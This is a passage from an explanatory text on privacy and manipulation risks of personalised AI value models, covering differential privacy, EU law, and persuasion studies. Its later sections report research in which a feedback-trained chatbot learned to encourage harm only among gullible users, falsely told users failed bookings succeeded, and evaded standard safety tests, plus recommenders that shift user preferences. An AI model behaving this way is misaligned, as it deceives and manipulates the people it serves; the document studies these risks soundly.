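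Federated learning also cannot hide information that the company needs to provide its service, such as which train Marta booked on the ticket site. The method is more useful for a chatbot that runs on her phone, because her choices between answers can stay on the device. The phone would also have to rank the answers itself, because sending her weights to a server would disclose them.

Some published methods for personalised reward models do not yet include privacy protections such as on-device storage and added noise. *EpiPersona* (2026) describes a system that keeps a detailed record of each user's preferences, and leaves both protections to future work. The paper warns that such a record could support surveillance or tailored persuasion.

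### Adding noise to each answer

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can affect a published result. A method M satisfies it with privacy parameter ε if

P(M(D) = r) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) = r)

for every possible result r and any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data. A smaller ε gives more protection. At ε = 1, replacing Marta's data with someone else's can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.72. Someone who already knows everyone else's data and thinks it equally likely that Marta chose the fast or the slow ticket could become at most 73 per cent sure of either after seeing the result.

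The simplest differentially private method is randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for embarrassing survey questions. Marta's phone reports her true choice with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the opposite. At ε = 1, p is 0.73. The site can't be sure what Marta chose, but it can correct for the false reports across many people. If customers actually choose the fast ticket 70 per cent of the time, the expected share of reports for it is

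0.731 × 0.7 + 0.269 × 0.3 = 0.592

To recover the true share, the site subtracts 0.269 from the reported share and divides by 0.731 − 0.269 = 0.462. The division more than doubles any chance error in the reported share. With n independent choices, the variance of the estimate is

- without added noise: 0.7 × 0.3 / n = 0.21/n
- with randomised answers: 0.592 × 0.408 / (0.462² × n) = 1.13/n

The site therefore needs about 5.4 times as many choices to estimate the 70 per cent preference with the same accuracy.

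### Why noise harms the personal estimate more

The noise increases the error of every estimate by the same proportion, but the error stays small when the population is large. The table gives the standard error in percentage points when the true preference is 70 per cent.

| Number of choices | True answers | Randomised answers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 43 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 10.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

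The site can still estimate the average to about a tenth of a point from one choice by each of a million customers, but it can infer almost nothing about Marta from her six randomised choices.

Protecting Marta also reduces accuracy more than the table shows, because privacy losses add up. Six reports at ε = 1 total ε = 6, which allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of about 400. To keep the total at 1, her phone would have to use ε = 1/6 for each choice and report the truth only 54 per cent of the time. The standard error of her estimate would then be 245 percentage points, which is worse than guessing. If a million people each reported six choices this way, the standard error of the average would be only about 0.25 percentage points.

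A better method of adding noise cannot remove this difference, because differential privacy requires the result to barely change when someone else's data replace Marta's, and an accurate estimate of her values has to change.

If customers trust the site with their true answers, it can add noise only to the averages it publishes, and much less is needed. Suppose every customer would pay between 0 and 100 euros to save an hour. In a group of 100, replacing one person's answer changes the average by at most 1 euro, so noise with a standard deviation of 1.40 euros is enough at ε = 1. That would hide the rise of 0.20 euros that gave Ines away. The standard deviation would be about a hundredth of a cent for the average of a million customers, compared with 141 euros for a single customer's answer.

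Noisy personal data also makes partial pooling favour the majority more. In the earlier example, where 30 per cent of customers are hurried and the rest are thrifty, one fast ticket gives a 79 per cent probability that the buyer is hurried. If the site sees only a randomised report of a fast ticket, the probability is 48 per cent, so the site would guess that the buyer is thrifty, like most customers.

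A system can avoid much of this harm by adding noise only to what leaves the phone. The phone receives slightly noisy population parameters and combines them with its owner's exact history. Small groups still lose some accuracy because they have fewer answers to average out the noise. For a group of 1,000 people who each report one randomised choice, the standard error in estimating a 70 per cent preference rises from 1.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

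*Privacy Without Regret* (2026) reports that developers have often used differential privacy when training reward models, but that few researchers have studied it for the later stage, when a reward model picks the best of several answers. Always picking the highest-scoring answer tends to favour answers the reward model has overrated. The paper's private methods add randomness to the choice, which also prevented this problem in tests on mathematics and general-knowledge questions.

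Differential privacy would not stop the site from inferring Marta's illness. The site learned from the whole survey that customers with the illness prefer seats near the toilet, and the result would be nearly the same without any one respondent. The method protects the people who answered, but the site can still apply what it learned from them to everyone else.

Tests of whether training leaks a rater's preferences can be hard to interpret. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) describes an attacker who tries to guess which of two answers a rater preferred by comparing a language model before and after training on the raters' choices. The paper cautions that a high success rate does not prove that the training leaked anything, because the attacker may be able to guess the preference from the answers alone.

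### Collecting less from each person

Pooling can also protect privacy, because it reduces how much data each person has to supply. In the earlier example about the value of an hour, partial pooling after one answer has the same expected error across customers as no pooling after five. In general, partial pooling reduces the number of answers needed from each person by σ²/τ², which is four in that example. A shorter history would leave less for a thief to steal or for an outsider to match with other records.

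But equal accuracy means the site knows as much about the average customer as it would have learned from five answers. More of that knowledge comes from other people's data, which the customer cannot see or withhold. Population data also replaces the most answers when people are much alike (small τ). In that case, most of what the site infers about someone is true of nearly everybody, so it is not very private.

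A company may have a better reason to collect less personal data if that data does not improve its predictions, as in the tests by Eldagla and colleagues. It could then delete the personal terms from its model, and the histories used to estimate them, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### What European law covers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to any information about an identified or identifiable person. That includes Marta's purchases and the site's estimate of her values, even if the estimate is wrong. Population averages are usually not covered, but an average that reveals what Ines would pay may be.

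The GDPR defines *profiling* as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their preferences, interests or behaviour. Fitting a value model to a named customer is therefore profiling, which the regulation allows only if the company has a legal basis for it. Article 22 gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. Refusing a loan could count as such a decision, though suggesting a train rarely would.

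Stricter rules apply to *special categories* of data. Article 9 generally prohibits processing data that reveal a person's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership, as well as data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation (Michael and Kostekoglou, 2026, *The Digital Omnibus*). It allows ten exceptions, including explicit consent.

In August 2022, the EU Court of Justice decided in case C-184/20 that these rules also cover information that someone could deduce. A Lithuanian court had asked about publishing data such as a spouse's name online. The Court held that publishing the name counts as processing special-category data because it can reveal sexual orientation. According to Inside Privacy, the ruling covers any personal data "liable indirectly to reveal sensitive information". Pinsent Masons (2022) add that the deduction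 may involve comparing the data with other information.

On a broad reading, the judgment would bring most detailed value models under Article 9. Kosinski and colleagues found that even one Like carries some information about a person's traits, and Marta's seat choices are evidence about her health. But inferring someone's sexual orientation from a spouse's name is much more certain than inferring an illness with a probability of 39 per cent. The judgment sets no minimum probability, so it is less clear how the rules apply to weak statistical evidence.

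In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing these laws in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The EU adopted the AI part on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Digital Policy Alert says this part permits some processing of special-category data to detect bias. This could help a company check whether a pooled model predicts a minority's choices less accurately, which requires knowing who belongs to the minority.

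The changes to the GDPR are not yet law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) notes that an early compromise draft among member states dropped the Commission's proposed changes to Article 22 and to the definition of personal data. The governments' agreed position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), keeps the current definition and adds safeguards to a proposed exception that would let companies process sensitive data when developing and operating AI systems. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

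The governments also want to clarify the status of pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each person's name. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records could be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for an independent recipient with no reasonably likely means of identifying anyone. If the ticket site sold its customers' value models without their names, the buyer's obligations would depend on how easily it could identify the customers. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that language models are making such identification much cheaper.

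## Use of personal value models to manipulate

The ticket site could harm Marta without leaking her value model, because a model that predicts her choices can also help the site change them. Suppose the site earns a commission on travel insurance, and her record indicates that the insurance isn't worth its price to her. The site could serve her by leaving the insurance out, or persuade her by explaining what the policy covers and letting her decide. It could also manipulate her by looking for whatever will make her buy, such as a warning that she might miss her children's bedtime.

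*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective hidden from them. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses incentive, intent, covertness and harm as its criteria. A system has an incentive to manipulate if doing so increases its reward in training. Secrecy is a useful but imperfect sign of manipulation, as *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) points out. For example, a countdown clock can rush a customer who knows why it is there.

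### Searching for what moves one person

To steer Marta, the site has to predict how she responds to messages as well as what she values. We can add a term for the message to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(buys after message m) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u + b(m)))

Here u is the value to Marta of having the insurance minus the value of going without it, and b(m) is the extra push from message m, which doesn't change what the insurance is worth to her. If u is −1, she buys 27 per cent of the time when given a plain description, for which b is 0. A note that most customers add insurance (b = 0.5) raises this to 38 per cent, and the bedtime warning (b = 1.5) raises it to 62 per cent. The site would serve Marta by picking the option she values most, but would manipulate her by picking the message with the largest b.

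If the note works best on the average customer, a site that knows nothing about Marta will show it to her, and personal data will raise the site's success rate from 38 to 62 per cent. If everyone responds most to the same message, personal data will add nothing. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) cites research suggesting that differences in which message people respond to most are rare in politics, where a persuasive message tends to move most groups in similar ways.

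A system that only observes Marta does not choose her messages, so the risk begins when someone uses its model to decide what she sees. Using the model this way also corrupts the data. If the site always shows the warning, Marta buys insurance 62 per cent of the time, and fitting the ordinary Bradley–Terry model gives the estimate that having it is worth 0.5 more to her than going without. More purchases would not correct the error, because only the sum of u and b can be estimated from them. A system that later used this estimate to shop for her would buy the insurance every time.

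Pooling data from customers who saw effective warnings spreads the mistake to newcomers, because the site will infer that people in general value insurance. To separate the two terms, the site would have to record which message each customer saw and sometimes show only the plain description.

### What personal information adds to persuasion

Experiments on personalised persuasion mostly measure influence in general, including honest argument, but they can still show how much personal information strengthens it. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* describes a 2017 field experiment by Matz and colleagues in which more than 3.5 million people took part on Facebook. Advertisements tailored to users' predicted personality traits (extraversion and openness to experience) had more effect on what people bought. The study did not claim that tailoring works on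 everyone.

In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) used language models to write the messages. In one experiment, 192 people read iPhone advertisements written for different personalities. When shown the advertisement aimed at extraverts, participants said they would pay about 33 dollars more for the phone for each additional standard deviation of extraversion. In a stricter test, each of 320 people saw only one version of each message. They rated matching messages as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on how much they said they would pay or donate.

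Ratings like these are weak evidence of influence. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* also found that people rated real political advertisements as more persuasive when the text suited their personality, but *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. Comparing a matching message with a mismatched one exaggerates the benefit of tailoring, and so does swapping personal terms between strangers. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals tailored to the wrong person did worse than generic ones in both experiments, while correctly tailored appeals raised more money than generic ones in only one.

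Other experiments measured people's opinions before and after an attempt to persuade them, or compared them with a control group's:

- Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write political messages using up to nine facts about each participant, such as their education and party. Other participants received a message written without personal information or one tailored to the wrong attributes.
- Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online with GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see six facts about the participant.
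- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models. Some models knew the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and some also had demographic and political information.
- Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers, in conversations with 6,923 people.

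The table separates the AI's general effect from the effect of giving it personal information. Points are shifts in agreement on a 0-to-100 scale, relative to a control group.

| Study | General effect of the AI | Added effect of personal information |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 6.2 points | −1.4 points (not significant) |
| Salvi and colleagues | Odds of higher agreement 22% above those for human debaters (not significant) | Odds a further 49% higher |
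| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 9.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 13.9 points | Not tested |

In Salvi and colleagues' study, personal information multiplied GPT-4's odds of persuading its opponent by about 1.49. The study is better known for a figure of 81 per cent, which is how much higher the odds were for GPT-4 with personal information than for human debaters without it. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as the gain from personalisation, although it includes the 22 per cent higher odds that GPT-4 had over the same debaters without personal information (1.81/1.22 = 1.49).

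These results conflict. Salvi and colleagues found a sizeable benefit from personal information, the 2025 study found a very small one, and Hackenburg and Margetts found none. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The study that found a very small benefit deserves the most weight because it had about 85 times as many participants as the debate experiment. Its 95 per cent interval was 0.22 to 0.64 points, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. In the debate experiment, only about 150 people faced each version of GPT-4, and the difference between the versions was only just significant (P = 0.04).

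The setting may explain part of the conflict. Salvi and colleagues assigned participants a side to argue, and in every condition except personalised GPT-4, people tended to move further towards the side they had just defended. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may have written for a stereotype of each group instead of for the person. They agree in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that their result does not rule out a benefit from personalisation.

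None of these chatbot experiments gave the AI a value model fitted to a long history of the person's choices. They show that a few demographic facts and stated opinions add little to a good general argument. A more detailed model might add more. Experiments that use single conversations could also miss influence that builds up over time. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a study in which personalisation made people more likely to see an AI as a friend than as a tool.

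### Persuasion that works on most people

The 2025 study also tested a search much like the one for Marta's insurance message. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot generated at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for open models, about five times the average effect of personalisation, but by only 0.6 points for commercial models. Someone who wants to influence people may therefore gain more from data on what persuades people in general than from data on one person.

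Telling the models to use facts and evidence added another 2.3 points compared with just telling them to be persuasive. It also made some of them less accurate. One version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 per cent of its claims with that instruction, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions.

In the 2026 experiments, AI systems changed opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and raised more than three times as much for charity as professional fundraisers. Their advantage over the debaters disappeared when they had to write as briefly and slowly as a person. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

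These experiments tested arguments about policy and appeals for a charity. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that comes closer to manipulation. Chatbots with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even without instructions on which tactics to use.

### Singling out susceptible users

A system can learn to manipulate without anyone giving it a hidden objective. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist to users who talked about temptations such as drugs or violence. Some users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded answers that encouraged the harmful behaviour, while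 the rest rewarded responsible advice.

The model learned to encourage harm only among gameable users, even when they made up 2 per cent of the population. Suppose 2 users in 100 reward encouragement and 98 reward caution. If the model treats everyone alike, it does best by always being cautious, which gets 98 thumbs-up. If it can tell the two groups apart, it can get all 100. Complete pooling often serves minorities badly, but here it would protect the vulnerable minority, whom personalisation exposes to harm.

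The model recognised gameable users from background information, which usually implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It also targeted them when the background did not mention gullibility. It had no separate profile of each user's weaknesses.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the problem. With 2 per cent of users gameable, the model scored about the same on them as it had before training. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75 per cent of it. Filtering harmful conversations out of the training data with another language model helped in some settings but not in others. In a booking task, the filter stopped the chatbot from falsely telling users that a failed booking had succeeded, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of booking.

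All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected manipulation. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in commercial chatbots. Paid raters are harder to target individually because the model usually knows nothing about them.

### Shifting preferences so that they are easier to satisfy

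A recommender system can also raise its success rate by changing what people want. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, studied systems that choose content to maximise engagement. Some preferences are easier to satisfy because more content suits them or people who hold them choose more predictably. A system that plans ahead therefore has an incentive to move people towards those preferences.

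In their simulation, users gradually adopted preferences that suited the content they expected to see. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximised immediate engagement, with one that planned ahead. They also trained a planner to maximise the sum of three scores:

engagement under current preferences + engagement under initial preferences + engagement under "natural" preferences

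Each score measures how well the chosen items suit a set of preferences. "Natural" preferences are the ones users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations.

| Preferences used to judge the items | Short-sighted | Planning ahead | Planning ahead with all three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

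The ordinary planner achieved the most engagement, but users would have found its items worthless by their original standards. The three-score objective largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which a company might not accept. The short-sighted recommender also shifted preferences, though less, so a ban on planning ahead would not solve the problem.

A company cannot observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to use past choices to predict how preferences would change. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overstated the ordinary planner's total, at 8.9 instead of 6.3. The researchers also designed the simulation so that recommenders would gain from shifting preferences, and real people's preferences may change in more complicated ways.

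Induced preference shifts corrupt the data differently from the insurance warning. Marta's purchases after the warning misrepresent what the insurance is worth to her. But if a recommender has changed her preferences, her new choices express them accurately, and a value model fitted to those choices will predict her well. Nothing in her recent record would show that the recommender had caused the change.

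Natural changes in values make the remedy harder to define. If a system judges its actions by Marta's initial preferences, it will resist changes that she welcomes, such as a new interest in music. If it uses her latest preferences, it can have an incentive to change them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight ways of defining what a system should aim for when it can influence people's preferences. Each one either fails to rule out undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious to be practical.

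### Limits on purpose, inspection and warnings

The ticket site could commit to using Marta's value model only to rank tickets and never to choose warnings or sales messages. EU data-protection law already restricts the reuse of personal data for incompatible purposes. This limit targets the step where harm begins, although outsiders may struggle to check whether a company respects it. The limit would not have stopped the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained, because it used information about people for its intended purpose, earning good ratings.

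Letting people inspect and correct their profiles helps when a profile is wrong, but it doesn't prevent manipulation based on accurate information. The bedtime warning works because Marta does want to be home in time, and correcting other errors in her profile could make the site's messages more effective. To protect herself, she would also need to know which messages are predicted to influence her and what the site's owner wants her to do. If the site uses a neural network trained on feedback, there may be no readable profile to show her.

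*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of pop-up warnings on political advertisements tailored to personality. Across three studies, the tailored advertisements remained more persuasive than other advertisements despite the warnings.

### What Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. This ban covers only techniques that appreciably impair someone's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Article 5 also prohibits systems that distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Both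 bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A company can break these rules without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the law covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. The meaning of "purposefully" is less clear when a system has learned to manipulate by itself. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, written while the law was a draft, suggests that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) considers inferring intent from the designers' aims, the product's purpose or its foreseeable effects, and says the question is unresolved.

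The requirement of significant harm excludes much everyday manipulation. If Marta spends a few euros on insurance she doesn't need, her loss is probably too small to qualify. Gullibility and loneliness are not on the list of vulnerabilities, so someone like the simulated therapy users might have to rely on the ban on manipulative techniques. Under the Act's preamble, ordinary advertising that complies with other laws is not in itself harmful manipulation.

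Gradual changes in preferences fit Article 5 poorly. If a recommender slowly changes what Marta wants, there may be no single decision that she would otherwise have made differently. By the time anyone investigates, she may say she is choosing exactly what she likes.
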